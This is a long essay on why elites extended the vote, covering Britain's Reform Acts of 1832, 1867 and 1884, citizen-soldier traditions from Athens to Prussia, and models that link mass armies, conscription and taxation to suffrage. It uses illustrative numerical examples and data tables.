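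Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the election of 1868. The 1867 Act had also increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the boroughs, where the party was weak, but by only 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong. Disraeli was therefore probably not trying to win the next election with the new votes. He may have been thinking further ahead, and the Conservatives did win in 1874.

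A better explanation is that the Conservatives passed their own bill in 1867 to limit their party's losses. If they had let reform fail, the Liberals could have returned with a version that moved many more seats from the counties to the boroughs. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that party rivalry shaped the terms of the reform, but they think both parties regarded some reform as inevitable because of pressure from outside parliament.

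They point to an economic downturn, the founding of the Reform League in 1865 and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, which began as a League meeting and turned into a confrontation with the police. Russell's reform bill had failed before the riots, so they did not put reform on the agenda. From 1859 until his death in 1865, the Liberal prime minister Palmerston, who opposed reform, had worked with the Conservative leader Lord Derby to keep the issue out of parliament. His death is a simpler explanation for its return. The riots may still help to explain why a Conservative government that had just defeated one reform thought it unsafe to do nothing.

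### The countryside in 1884

The 1884 Act gave householders in the counties the voting rights that those in the towns already had. Farm laborers gained the vote more than fifty years after the Swing riots, so it is difficult to see their enfranchisement as a response to that threat.

Acemoglu and Robinson cite a historian who thought the new agitation in 1884 was important. But according to Aidt and Franck, Liberal and Radical leaders organized that year's disturbances to put pressure on their more cautious Whig allies. If so, the governing party was using the crowds rather than giving in to them. Demonstrations could still frighten the House of Lords, where Conservatives held up the bill until the parties agreed on new constituency boundaries.

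The Liberals had an obvious interest in giving votes to laborers whose landlords were often Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson count the 1885 election as a Liberal defeat and therefore as evidence against this motive. But the Liberals remained the largest party, though without a majority.

### Better government without a threat

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico offer an explanation that does not depend on any threat to the elites. When few people can vote, politicians can win by handing out jobs, contracts and other favors. As more people gain the vote, the same money spent on favors buys less support, and politicians do better by promising things that benefit everyone.

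An invented example shows how extending the vote can help the existing elite. Suppose that 100 men can vote and the government has 100 to spend. One candidate promises clean water, which is worth 1.5 to every citizen. His rival wins by promising all the money to 51 voters, who get almost 2 each. If 400 people can vote, the rival needs 201 of them and can offer only about 0.5 each, so clean water wins. An original voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect favors worth 1, less than the 1.5 he gets from clean water, so he gains from letting in the other 300. Men who are certain of receiving favors lose, but as long as they are a minority, a majority of the elite favors reform.

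The example leaves out the danger that new voters will tax the old ones, which many opponents of reform feared. It also fits the 1832 Act poorly. After the Act, 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters, and bribery and intimidation continued until the secret ballot of 1872 and a law against corrupt practices in 1883. The example fits the years after 1867 much better, when the government opened the civil service to entry by public examination and, under the Education Act of 1870, committed itself to schooling for every child.

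These changes show what politicians did once they had more voters, but not why an earlier parliament extended the vote. In the model, a majority of the elite wants reform, but the historian Maurice Cowling, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought that most MPs in 1867 were deeply suspicious of a wider franchise and that their leaders had to push them into it.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* applies a related idea to 1832. On this view, an elite shares the vote when it can't pay for a valuable public project alone and needs others to contribute more. This is a version of the argument that rulers need taxpayers, and the men enfranchised in 1832 did have property to tax.

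### Were they needed as workers or soldiers?

Britain had no conscription until 1916, so its nineteenth-century governments could not send most of their citizens to war and had no need to reward them for going. Theories that link the vote to mass armies therefore don't apply to any of the three Acts.

Vesperoni and Wärneryd propose a military explanation that doesn't depend on soldiers' willingness to fight. They assume that everyone benefits equally from the territory a country controls but pays for its defense in proportion to income. If the tax is 5 percent, a man who earns 300 pays 15 and a man who earns 60 pays 3, so the poorer man wants a larger army. Giving poorer men the vote commits the country to higher military spending. Rival countries may then spend less, which benefits the elite.

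Vesperoni and Wärneryd note that the three reforms coincided with stages of British colonial expansion. But Britain was expanding its empire for most of the century, so almost any reform would have coincided with some expansion. Disraeli's speech about working-class pride in the empire supports their argument a little, though he might have said the same thing simply to win working-class votes.

There is little evidence that employers' need for labor won the vote either. The Swing rioters were poor and often unemployed, and they destroyed threshing machines because the machines took their work. They were dangerous partly because farmers needed them less. The townsmen who gained the vote in 1867 had more bargaining power, and opponents of reform worried about their trade unions. Yet the pressure on parliament came mainly from demonstrations, not strikes, and British workers could still go to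 prison for breaking an employment contract until 1875.

### Taxes and inequality after reform

If people wanted the vote to obtain a larger share of the country's wealth, reform should have led to redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it did, citing a more progressive tax system and a rise in taxes from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. But they also write that this share more than doubled in the thirty years after 1870 and then doubled again, which contradicts those figures because it would have brought taxes to more than 32 percent. The major welfare programs, including state pensions and health and unemployment insurance, date from 1906 to 1914, a generation after the last of the three Acts.

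School enrollment rose sooner, from 40 percent of ten-year-olds in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. This fits the idea that new voters got more from the state, but it fits Lizzeri and Persico's theory at least as well.

Acemoglu and Robinson measure inequality with estimates that Jeffrey Williamson published in 1985. These use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.55 in 1881 and 0.443 in 1901. Inequality therefore peaked just after the second Reform Act, as their theory predicts.

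Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the series is disputed. The economic historian Charles Feinstein argued in 1988 that the rise and fall in inequality depended on unreliable data about the pay of a few occupations, and that it probably changed little over the century. Even if Williamson was right, the figures measure earnings, which do not directly reflect taxes or benefits. Much of the fall also happened before the welfare programs existed. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall to the growing number of skilled workers, and better schools could have added to that number only gradually.

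### A verdict for each Act

Fear of revolt was probably necessary for the reform of 1832. The riots helped elect a parliament that would pass it, and the Days of May overcame the last resistance. But the Whigs already wanted a limited reform, and the bill would not have survived its first vote without organized public support and concessions to county landowners. The result was an alliance with the middle class against the threat of revolt from below.

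In 1867, popular pressure made it risky for the Conservatives to do nothing, but it did not require them to go further than the Liberals. Party rivalry better explains why they did, particularly Disraeli's weak position in parliament and his wish to control how seats were distributed.

Party advantage is the most convincing explanation for the 1884 Act, because there is little sign of any threat beyond what the governing party had helped to create. The 1867 Act had made working men the majority of voters in the towns, so a party that refused the vote to working men in the villages risked losing votes as well as facing demonstrations.

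## The citizen-soldier from Athens to the French Revolution

Military service played almost no part in Britain's nineteenth-century reforms, but the idea that those who defend a state deserve a say in running it is much older. Greek writers argued about it in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. In many of the best-known cases, rights came before service or never came at all, though people who cite the idea often assume that service came first and rights followed.

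### Men who bought their own armor

The main soldiers of the Greek city-states were hoplites, heavy infantry who fought in close ranks and paid for their own shields, spears and armor. In *Politics*, Aristotle described how they gained power. After the early kings fell, battles depended on cavalry, so the men who could afford horses governed. As cities grew and heavy infantry became stronger, more men shared in government. Aristotle approved, and thought that only those who carried arms should govern.

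Modern historians built on this passage a theory of a "hoplite revolution", in which farmers won political rights because armies needed them for the new style of fighting. In an interview with Collin (2023), the historians Roel Konijnendijk and Fernando Echeverría count Max Weber among the theory's forerunners and say that the evidence for it amounts to a few lines of Aristotle. Aristotle was describing events centuries before his time and had little except poetry to go on.

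Raaflaub, in *Archaic and Classical Greece*, also rejects the theory. Hoplite equipment appears in tombs from about 725 BC, but its design suggests that Greeks were already used to fighting in large groups. If so, ordinary farmers had been useful in war long before cities wrote their rights into law. Raaflaub thinks that cities did so mainly to end feuds and abuses among the aristocrats, and that being a hoplite helped determine who was included but did not cause the reform. He makes exceptions for Sparta, where citizens had to guard constantly against a large enslaved population, and for Athens in the fifth century.

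Historians also disagree about how many hoplites had full rights. In 594 BC the Athenian lawgiver Solon divided citizens into four classes by the size of their harvests, and historians traditionally identified the third class, the *zeugitai*, with the hoplites. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series by the historian Bret Devereaux, cites Hans van Wees's calculation that a man needed about 18 acres to qualify for this class. A man with that much land could live off the work of others, and too few Athenians owned that much to fill the army. On van Wees's figures, most hoplites belonged to the lowest class, the *thetes*, and served without the political privileges of the richer men beside them. Raaflaub thinks the recorded harvest requirement is far too high, in which case more hoplites would have qualified as *zeugitai*. Sparta is a clearer case of service without rights, because the *perioikoi*,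 free men from the surrounding communities, fought as hoplites but had no part in Spartan politics.

### The rowers of Athens

In the late 480s BC the Athenians decided to rely on a fleet of triremes against the Persians. Each of these warships needed 170 rowers, and a rower did not have to buy armor, so poor men could serve. The Greek fleet defeated the Persians at Salamis in 480.

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a pamphlet by an unknown writer whom historians call the Old Oligarch, argues that it was right for the poor in Athens to have more than the rich, since they manned the ships and gave the city its strength. The writer held this view even though he despised democracy. Aristotle called sailors and light infantry "wholly democratic" and warned that an oligarchy that recruits such a force from the poor "raises a power against itself". He advised oligarchs to train their own sons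 as light infantry and to admit some of the common people to government.

Poor Athenians could take part in the Assembly about a century before the great fleet existed, because Solon's constitution gave every citizen that right, according to Stoa, a publisher of online work on the ancient world. The rowers also did not benefit politically right after Salamis. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a history by Aristotle or possibly his pupils, control of the state passed to the Areopagus, an aristocratic council, because it had paid each crew member eight drachmas to go on board. The statesman Pericles later turned Athens further toward sea power, which, according to the same history, gave the masses confidence in themselves. Under Pericles the Athenians also limited citizenship to people with two citizen parents. The fleet seems to have strengthened the voice of men who were already citizens,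 while the law made it harder for anyone else to become one.

The best evidence that rowers had leverage comes from 411 BC, when a group known as the Four Hundred overthrew the democracy in Athens. Rosenbloom recounts that the crews of the Athenian fleet, then at the island of Samos, refused to accept the new regime, formed their own democratic government and removed commanders they suspected of disloyalty. They could do this because they held the ships the city depended on, and their military service helped citizens recover rights they had lost.

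Most people in Athens had no vote, because women, slaves and *metics* (resident foreigners) could not take part in the Assembly. Book and Sword's *Staring Evil in the Face* cites an estimate by van Wees of three slaves for every free person in the late fourth century. That is at the high end. An older estimate for Greece as a whole is that a quarter of the population was enslaved.

Many of these people rowed too. The historian Peter Hunt found that slaves served extensively in the Athenian navy as paid oarsmen, according to a BMCR (2006) review of a book on armed slaves. On some ships they made up more than half of the rowers. This is a serious problem for the view that rowing earned men the vote. In *The Athenian Navy*, Potts (2013) notes that ancient writings strongly support the supposed link between the fleet and democracy, but finds recent challenges to that link convincing.

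Athens did make some concessions to the excluded groups it needed. The Old Oligarch complained that nobody there could strike a slave or a metic, and explained that the city needed metics for its trades and its fleet. Better treatment was a much smaller concession than the vote. The Athenians went further in 406 BC, when they were desperate for crews. They freed slaves who rowed at the battle of Arginusae and may have made them citizens. This is one of the few ancient cases in which service clearly came before rights.

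### Machiavelli's militia

Rulers who did not want to depend on their own people could hire foreigners, but hired soldiers also had leverage over them. In Corinth, a mercenary commander named Timophanes made himself tyrant.

Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic from 1498 to 1512, had seen how unreliable mercenaries could be. In 1499 Florence's hired general, Paolo Vitelli, broke off an assault on the rebel city of Pisa after his guns had breached the wall, and the Florentines beheaded him for treason. Machiavelli later argued in *The Prince* that a mercenary's wage is too small to make him willing to die for his employer. He added that an incompetent captain will lose the war and a talented one may turn on the state that pays him.

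Machiavelli wanted Florence to raise its own soldiers, and in December 1506 its government passed a militia ordinance that he had drafted. The government aimed to enroll about 10,000 infantry from the countryside around the city. These men had no political rights in Florence, where only about 3,000 citizens could sit in the governing Great Council. Machiavelli advised against starting with the larger subject towns, because they might use their weapons to break away. Officers came from outside the districts they commanded and were regularly reassigned so that none could build a personal following.

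Machiavelli knew that soldiers could bargain. In his *Discourses on Livy*, he described how the common people of early Rome refused to enlist when they wanted a new law, and how the nobles had to give them part of what they asked for. Florence's militia rules made such collective refusal harder, and nobody offered the recruits a place in the Great Council in return for their service.

Florence's militia helped blockade Pisa until it surrendered in 1509. But in August 1512 a Spanish army attacked Prato, a town near Florence, and the militia defending it fled. The Spaniards massacred the inhabitants, the republic collapsed within days, and the Medici family returned to power. The militiamen had no political rights, but they were also poorly trained and facing experienced soldiers, so their defeat doesn't show how they would have fought as citizens.

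Florence armed its citizens in 1528, after another revolt had expelled the Medici, and they helped the city hold out against a siege for ten months. These men already had political rights when they took up arms.

### Property, muskets and the vote

In 1647, after the English Parliament's army had defeated the king, some of its soldiers argued in debates at Putney, near London, that men who had risked their lives should be able to vote. Henry Ireton, a senior officer, replied that the vote belonged to men with a permanent stake in the country, by which he meant property. A committee of officers and soldiers proposed a compromise that would have given the vote to anyone who had fought for Parliament before June 1645, but Parliament never enacted it.

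James Harrington took a different view in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), his plan for an English republic. He argued that an army has to be fed, so whoever owns the land can support the army and will eventually control the state. If a king owns most of the land, he can rule absolutely, but if ordinary freeholders own most of it, only a republic will be stable. Harrington therefore proposed limiting how much land one person could hold. His citizens would serve on horseback if they had more than £100 a year and on foot if they had less. Servants would be neither soldiers nor citizens, because they depended on someone else for a living. In this scheme, property qualifies a man for both military service and political rights, so neither is a reward for the other.

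Americans adopted much of this thinking. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 described a militia drawn from "the body of the people" as the safe defense of a free state and warned against standing armies in peacetime. The federal Constitution gave Congress power to call out the militia but let the states appoint its officers. The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, protected the right to bear arms and called a well-regulated militia necessary to a free state, but neither it nor the earlier provisions gave militiamen the vote.

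In 1792 Congress required nearly every free white man aged 18 to 44 to enroll in the militia and bring his own musket. Many of these men couldn't vote, because most states still required voters to own property or pay taxes. Some states later accepted militia service instead, including Mississippi in 1817, Connecticut in 1818 and New York, for white men only, in 1821. By then men had owed this duty for a generation, so they could have claimed the vote on the basis of service years before these states granted it.

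### France in 1793 and after

In December 1789 Edmond Dubois-Crancé, a deputy in France's revolutionary assembly, proposed that every citizen should be a soldier and every soldier a citizen. His colleagues rejected conscription and limited the vote to men who paid a tax worth three days' wages. In 1790 they made an exception for soldiers who had served for 16 years.

France went to war in April 1792. That August an armed crowd in Paris overthrew the monarchy, and almost all men except servants could vote in the elections that followed. The war contributed, because defeats had made Parisians suspect the king of treason. But the decisive pressure came from people who could seize the capital, not from soldiers threatening to stop fighting.

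In June 1793 the new assembly, the Convention, adopted a constitution that gave the vote to men from the age of 21 and declared all Frenchmen to be soldiers. On August 23, with foreign armies on French soil, it decreed the *levée en masse*, a mobilization of the whole population until the enemy was gone. The decree therefore also assigned duties to people who did not have the right to vote.

| Group | Duty under the decree | Vote under the 1793 constitution |
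|---|---|---|
| Young men | Fight; unmarried men and childless widowers aged 18 to 25 go first | From age 21 |
| Married men | Make weapons and transport supplies | Yes |
| Women | Make tents and clothes, and work in hospitals | No |
| Children | Turn old linen into bandages | No |
| Old men | Go to public squares to encourage the soldiers and preach hatred of kings | Yes |

The decree banned conscripts from paying a substitute to serve for them. Historians usually estimate that it raised about 300,000 men, though some doubt that 1793 was a turning point in the size of armies. When the new soldiers left home, the constitution promised them the vote. In October, while they were fighting, the Convention suspended the constitution until peace came, and no election ever took place under it.

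The French constitution of 1795 again required voters to pay a direct tax, but it exempted men who had fought in at least one campaign for the republic. This is the clearest reward for military service in the period. The reward was small because these voters only chose electors, who then chose the deputies. An elector had to own or rent substantial property, and veterans were not exempt from that rule. Only about 30,000 men served as electors.

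In September 1798, France made conscription permanent, with unmarried men aged 20 to 25 liable for service. The government had annulled many election results in 1797 and did so again in May 1798. When a revolt against conscription broke out that autumn in the Belgian territories France had annexed, the government sent troops. Napoleon took power in 1799 and kept conscription, while elections came to matter little.

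### Prussia takes the army without the parliament

Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst and the other officers who rebuilt it believed French soldiers fought better partly because they felt the state was theirs. The Prussian government tried to create that feeling without giving up control. It announced the end of serfdom in 1807. In 1808 it restricted flogging in the army, opened officer posts to commoners and allowed propertied townsmen to elect local councils. In 1813 it raised a national militia against Napoleon, and in 1814 it made all men liable for military service.

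None of these reforms created a parliament. King Frederick William III promised a representative assembly for the whole kingdom in May 1815, as Prussia mobilized again to fight Napoleon, who had returned to power. Napoleon lost at Waterloo four weeks later, and the king never kept his promise, which is an example of the commitment problem.

Prussia shows that a government could fill a large conscript army without offering the vote, at least when its people also had an occupier to drive out. The citizen-soldier ideal gave veterans a good argument for political rights, but rulers could ignore it. The Athenian crews at Samos did not have to rely on that argument, because they still controlled their ships. Prussian veterans went home, and in the 1820s the king set up provincial assemblies that were dominated by landowners and could only advise him.

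The crown eventually had to go further because it needed money. A law of 1820 had barred the government from taking on new debt without the consent of a national assembly. In 1847 Frederick William's son wanted to borrow for a railway to East Prussia, so he called the provincial assemblies together in Berlin. The delegates refused to approve the loan unless he let them meet regularly.

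## Mass armies and the price of willing soldiers

Under the Prussian law of 1814, the state could conscript a man, but he could still fire high or hang back when his officers weren't looking. Ticchi and Vindigni ask what rulers have to offer such men to make them fight hard, and when they have to offer the vote because money is not enough.

### What makes a conscript fight hard

In the model, a rich elite governs and the poor make up the army. The country wins a war only if enough soldiers fight hard. If it loses, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on. The elite can promise to tax incomes after the war and divide the proceeds equally among everyone, except that soldiers whom officers caught shirking would never get a share.

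A soldier then fights hard if

β × *d* × (*V* − *X*) ≥ *c*

Here *c* is the cost to him of fighting hard, with the danger and misery converted into income, and *d* is the chance that officers catch him if he shirks. *V* is the value of his future from next year onward if he still receives the benefits, and *X* is its value if he has lost them. The discount factor β applies because the benefits start only next year.

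To illustrate with invented numbers, take the society from the earlier example of revolt, where the average income is 1, a poor person earns 0.5, a rich person earns 3, the highest workable tax is 40 percent and β is 0.9. Suppose that fighting hard is as bad for a man as losing 0.6 in income, which is more than a poor person earns in a year, and that officers catch one shirker in four. Every war is followed by an uneasy year, and there is an even chance that fighting resumes the year after that. If it doesn't, peace settles and the chance of war drops to 5 percent a year.

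If the poor have the vote, they set the tax at 40 percent, and each person receives 0.4 a year permanently, which is worth 4. A man who keeps his benefits will also have to fight hard in later wars, which lowers that value by an expected 0.75 or so, so *V* − *X* is 3.25. The left side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.25 × 3.25, or 0.73. That is more than 0.6, so he fights hard, whereas he would shirk if he had no benefits to lose.

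### When money is not enough

The elite would rather pay benefits and stay in power, since it can then keep the tax as low as the soldiers will accept. But only the prospect of another war stops it from cutting the benefits later, because soldiers it has cheated will not fight.

Suppose a defeat would cost everyone 60 percent of their income. Paying the full 40 percent tax forever costs a rich person 8 in total. If the elite broke its promise in the uneasy year, it could expect to lose 9.6, because the next war might be close, so it would keep the promise. Once peace had settled, breaking the promise would cost it only 5, and it would stop paying the full amount. Soldiers can foresee this, so they will believe in a tax of at most 23 percent in settled years. A promise of that size is worth 0.48 to a soldier, less than the cost of 0.6 he must bear. The vote solves this problem because the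 elite grants it while it still fears another war and, in the model, can never take it back.

| Income lost in a defeat | Worth to a soldier of the largest believable cash promise (he needs 0.6) | Elite's expected loss if it withholds the vote after the war (the vote costs it 8) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 | 6.4 | No concession; soldiers shirk and the country loses |
| 60% | 0.48 | 9.6 | The vote |
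| 80% | 0.62 | 12.7 | Benefits without the vote |

With these numbers, the elite grants the vote only if a defeat would cost between about 50 and 77 percent of income. Below that range, the elite would rather lose the war than share power. Above it, the elite fears the next war enough to keep paying even in settled times, so soldiers accept money instead of the vote. This is why Ticchi and Vindigni expect democracy under an intermediate foreign threat. Fighting also has to be quite unpleasant. If its disutility to a man were below about 0.45, cash would be enough whenever the elite was willing to concede anything.

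Two of the model's assumptions seem doubtful. Its citizens live forever, so the men whom the elite cheats are the same men who refuse to fight next time. In reality a new generation may fight the next war, and its men would have to refuse because of a promise broken to their fathers. The condition also depends on shirkers losing their benefits. If a government provides schools and pensions for everyone, including men who shirked at the front, *V* is no greater than *X*, and the prospect of democracy gives no individual soldier a reason to risk his life. Britain's 1918 reform did suspend the voting rights of many conscientious objectors for five years, but those men had refused openly, while the problem in the model is men who shirk unseen.

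### Keeping a wartime promise

The model helps explain why the King of Prussia could break his promise of a representative assembly after 1815. The great powers' settlement kept Europe fairly peaceful for decades, so he had little reason to fear that disappointed soldiers would soon fail him in another war. In April 1917 his descendant, Kaiser Wilhelm II, promised that after the war he would reform Prussia's three-class voting system, which gave the votes of the rich more weight. Ticchi and Vindigni think he might have kept this promise if Germany had won, but we can't know because revolution came first.

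Britain fits the details of the model less well. Rulers in the model cannot change the constitution during a war, but Parliament passed the reform in February 1918, a few weeks before a major German offensive. Britain still needed its soldiers then, so the timing supports the general idea of a bargain, but not the more specific claim that fear of the next war makes rulers keep their word.

Ticchi and Vindigni use geography to explain why Germany, unlike Britain and the United States, built a welfare state without democracy. Germany had enemies on both sides, while the sea protected the other two, so the danger they faced was intermediate. But Ticchi and Vindigni do not measure this danger, and almost any country could be classed as intermediate after it has democratized. They also argue that Latin America and Africa developed neither stable democracy nor welfare states because those regions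 had little mass warfare in the twentieth century. Costa Rica does not fit this argument well, since it abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since.

### Handing the arms budget to poorer voters

Vesperoni and Wärneryd's account of the British reforms assumes that poorer voters want more arms because they pay less of the cost. An elite might therefore give them the vote to intimidate a rival. This link between war and the vote does not depend on anyone's willingness to fight.

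Suppose two countries compete for territory worth 1 and divide it in proportion to their arms. The middle voter by income earns 2 in the stronger country and 3 in the weaker one. The countries spend 0.12 and 0.08 on arms, so the stronger one controls 60 percent of the territory. It then gives the vote to enough poorer people to bring the middle voter's income down to 1. The new middle voter wants to spend 0.19, the rival cuts its spending to 0.06, and the stronger country's share rises to 75 percent.

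The old middle voter gains slightly, since the territory is now worth 0.375 to him after taxes instead of 0.36. He gains only because the rival cuts its spending. If the rival had kept spending 0.08, the same arms budget would have left him with about 0.33. Announcing a bigger budget would not be enough, because the rival knows that he would want to cut it again. The vote makes this threat to the rival believable, just as it makes promises believable in the other models.

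In the two-country case, the weaker country would do better to narrow its electorate. Vesperoni and Wärneryd point out that Germany, Italy and Japan extended the vote around the time of the First World War and then became dictatorships, while Britain and the United States remained democratic. But the theory implies that democracies should arm more, and the three dictatorships rearmed faster in the 1930s. The theory also assumes that poor people bear little of the burden of war, which stops being true when the government conscripts them. Its historical evidence covers only four to eight leading powers in each period, so it cannot explain why small countries extended the vote.

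### How armies became so large

Ticchi and Vindigni's argument requires an army drawn from much of the population. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the share of a population used in war the military participation ratio. He argued in *Military Organization and Society* that a high ratio tends to reduce social privilege, because rulers who are fighting for survival cannot risk passive resistance from the masses. In the First World War, Germany and France drafted about 20 percent of their people and Britain about 13 percent. The ratio measures how much rulers need people to fight, but not whether those people can refuse.

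Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, investigated what made mass armies possible. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, giving them 443 yearly observations of a country at war.

| Century | Average size of an army at war | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
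| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before the railway, armies lived off the land they crossed because they could not bring enough food with them. A force of a million men would have eaten all the food in the area and starved. France first used railways on a large scale in war in 1859, in its Italian campaign. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was about 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, when precise long-range missiles were becoming practical, the share fell by about the same amount.

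These figures show little sign that the French Revolution made armies larger. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, Onorato and colleagues find that the share of people serving in wartime armies was 0.3 percentage points higher in the decades after 1789 than before, a statistically insignificant difference. Even in France, the increase was smaller than many historians have assumed. Nationalism may have mattered later, once railways helped governments feed the men it inspired. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, since schools taught national loyalty, and find that it was associated with larger armies only in countries with many railways.

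Dates alone are weak evidence, because many other things changed in the same years. Onorato and colleagues also compared army size with the length of each country's railways. An extra 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Governments that wanted big armies might have built more track, but separate research suggests that those expecting war tended to take over existing railways instead. A bigger problem is that much of the pattern comes from the two world wars. Excluding the first makes little difference, but excluding both changes the results considerably. The evidence on missiles is weaker still, because countries acquired them at about the same time as nuclear weapons.

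The study also found that democracies mobilized an extra 1.3 percent or so of their population during wars. This could mean that large armies produced democracy, or that people with political rights were more willing to serve.

If railways made mass armies possible, governments most needed ordinary men as soldiers between about 1860 and 1970. Many countries extended the vote in that period, but often long after they introduced universal conscription. Men in Austria got an equal vote in 1907, 39 years after conscription became universal. The gap was 52 years in Japan (1873 to 1925) and 43 years in Russia (1874 to 1917).

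### Conscription in wartime and the male vote

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether conscription makes governments extend the vote. They combined existing records on armies, wars and voting rights from 1817 to the early 2000s, and kept only the years in which a country still denied some men the vote. This left 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the vote, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

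| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The table shows the estimated chance that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year, after controlling for income, growth, urbanization, land ownership and dependence on oil and minerals. Neither conscription nor war alone made much difference. This may be why Aidt and Jensen, who did not consider conscription separately, found war an unreliable predictor of reform.

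Ingesson and colleagues tested whether governments were rewarding soldiers or were afraid of them. They reasoned that a reward would go specifically to men, since few women served, and would come during the war, when soldiers were risking their lives. Fear would peak just after the fighting, when armed men came home, and would lead to wider reforms, such as governments that answer to parliament. The results favored the reward explanation. Conscription did not make a full transition to democracy more likely, even right after a war, and had no reliable effect on women's suffrage. It also did not protect democracies from military coups.

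This way of separating the two explanations assumes that soldiers cannot threaten their rulers while they are fighting an enemy. But in February 1917 the garrison of the Russian capital mutinied in the middle of the war and brought down the Tsar, and German sailors mutinied in 1918 before the armistice. Frightened rulers might also offer the vote because this gives away less than handing over control of the government. The study matches reforms to war in the previous year, so some of its wartime reforms came just after the fighting ended, although the result holds when it uses war in the same year.

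The result is also based on few cases. Conscription was in force in 87 percent of the years studied, and only 837 country-years have complete data. If war and conscription were unrelated, only about 15 of those would combine a war with a volunteer army. The high figure for conscription in wartime is probably based on about a dozen reforms. It is good evidence that such reforms tended to come while conscripts were fighting, but weaker evidence that a country fighting with volunteers would have behaved differently.

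Even if the result is correct, it does not confirm Ticchi and Vindigni's mechanism. In their model, the vote motivates soldiers because it gives the poor control over taxes. A vote for a weak parliament doesn't give them that control, and the lack of any effect on full democracy suggests that governments often gave conscripts the vote without it. The two studies also interpret imperial Germany in opposite ways. Ingesson and colleagues treat its male suffrage of 1871 as a case of a conscript army winning the vote, while Ticchi and Vindigni treat the empire as an autocracy that rewarded its soldiers with social insurance. But most of the new empire's men had been able to vote for a parliament since 1867, before the war with France.

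Rulers may also have rewarded soldiers because it seemed fair. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister in 1918, wrote five years later that conscription had made the country realize the injustice of forcing millions of men to risk their lives for policies they had no share in making. He may have been flattering his own government, but if he was right, soldiers did not need to threaten their rulers to be rewarded. The same sense of fairness could also explain the veterans' pensions and higher taxes on the rich that followed mass wars.

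### Armies that fought for dictators

The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany each conscripted many millions of men who had no real say in government, and most of them fought hard for years. One possible reason is that rulers can satisfy the model's condition by making *X* smaller instead of *V* larger. Suppose the elite in the example offers no benefits, but the army shoots every shirker it catches, so that *X* is 0. The left side of the condition becomes about 0.96, compared with 0.73 under democracy, so in this example terror works better than the vote and the elite gives up nothing.

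The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both used coercion to keep soldiers fighting. In July 1942 Stalin forbade his troops to retreat without orders, sent offenders to penal units and placed detachments behind unreliable divisions to stop men who fled. The German army executed 48 of its own soldiers in the First World War and at least 15,000 in the Second.

Fear of punishment was probably only part of why Soviet soldiers fought. They also had good reason to expect that their families would be enslaved or killed if Germany won. Ticchi and Vindigni leave this motive out because one man's effort does not decide a war, so a selfish soldier would leave the fighting to others. Real soldiers often don't reason that way. A severe foreign threat can therefore make men fight even if their rulers promise them nothing, which weakens the bargaining power that the threat was supposed to give them.

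Material rewards also played a part. In the 1940s, the Chinese Communists redistributed landlords' property in the areas where they recruited soldiers. Onorato and colleagues mention this as an example of a mass army whose soldiers had gained new rights without competitive elections. It resembles the case of benefits without the vote, except that land is harder to take back than a yearly payment. The Communist government still took the land back in the 1950s, when it moved the peasants into collective farms.

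Tsarist Russia shows the limits of coercion. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II freed the serfs and later introduced universal conscription, but he did not create a national parliament. His grandson Nicholas II accepted one during the revolution of 1905 but soon restricted who could elect it. The army still fought for two and a half years after war broke out in 1914. In February 1917 the government ordered troops in the capital to fire on demonstrators. Some obeyed, but within days most of the garrison had joined the demonstrators. Punishment in the model requires no resources and always works, but a real government needs soldiers who are willing to punish other soldiers.

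Coerced soldiers may also fight less well. Ticchi and Vindigni cite a 2002 study by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, which found that soldiers from democracies showed better leadership and more initiative in battle than soldiers from other states with similar economies. Officers can more easily spot a man who runs away than one who misses a chance to advance. But the German and Soviet armies were formidable without this advantage, so rulers willing to kill enough of their own men did not have to offer the vote.

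### Men who voted before total war

In many other cases, men gained the vote without a mass army or a major war. In 1910, before any European country had fought a total war, voters made up 33 percent of Norway's population and 29 percent of France's, but only 18 percent of Britain's and 8 percent of Italy's. Italy's share was lower than Britain's even though Italy had conscription and Britain did not. Norway gave all men the vote in 1898 while it was arming against Sweden, so military need may have helped, although no war followed.

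Ingesson and colleagues' data are little help with the earliest cases, because a country drops out once all its men can vote. The United States, where most white men had the vote by the middle of the nineteenth century, is not in their analysis of male suffrage. The historian Alexander Keyssar, whom Ticchi and Vindigni quote, argues that some Americans supported a wider vote after the War of 1812 because they wanted poorer men to keep serving in the militia. That is a bargain over military service, but on a far smaller scale than the model describes.

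New Zealand gave all men the vote in 1879 and did not conscript anyone for an overseas war until 1916. Finland had the largest share of voters in Europe in 1910, at 45 percent of the population, because women could vote there too. It was then part of the Russian Empire, and the Tsar had given up drafting Finns after widespread resistance, so Finland paid him instead. The Finns won their new parliament in 1906, after a general strike.

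## Military service by excluded groups as a claim to rights

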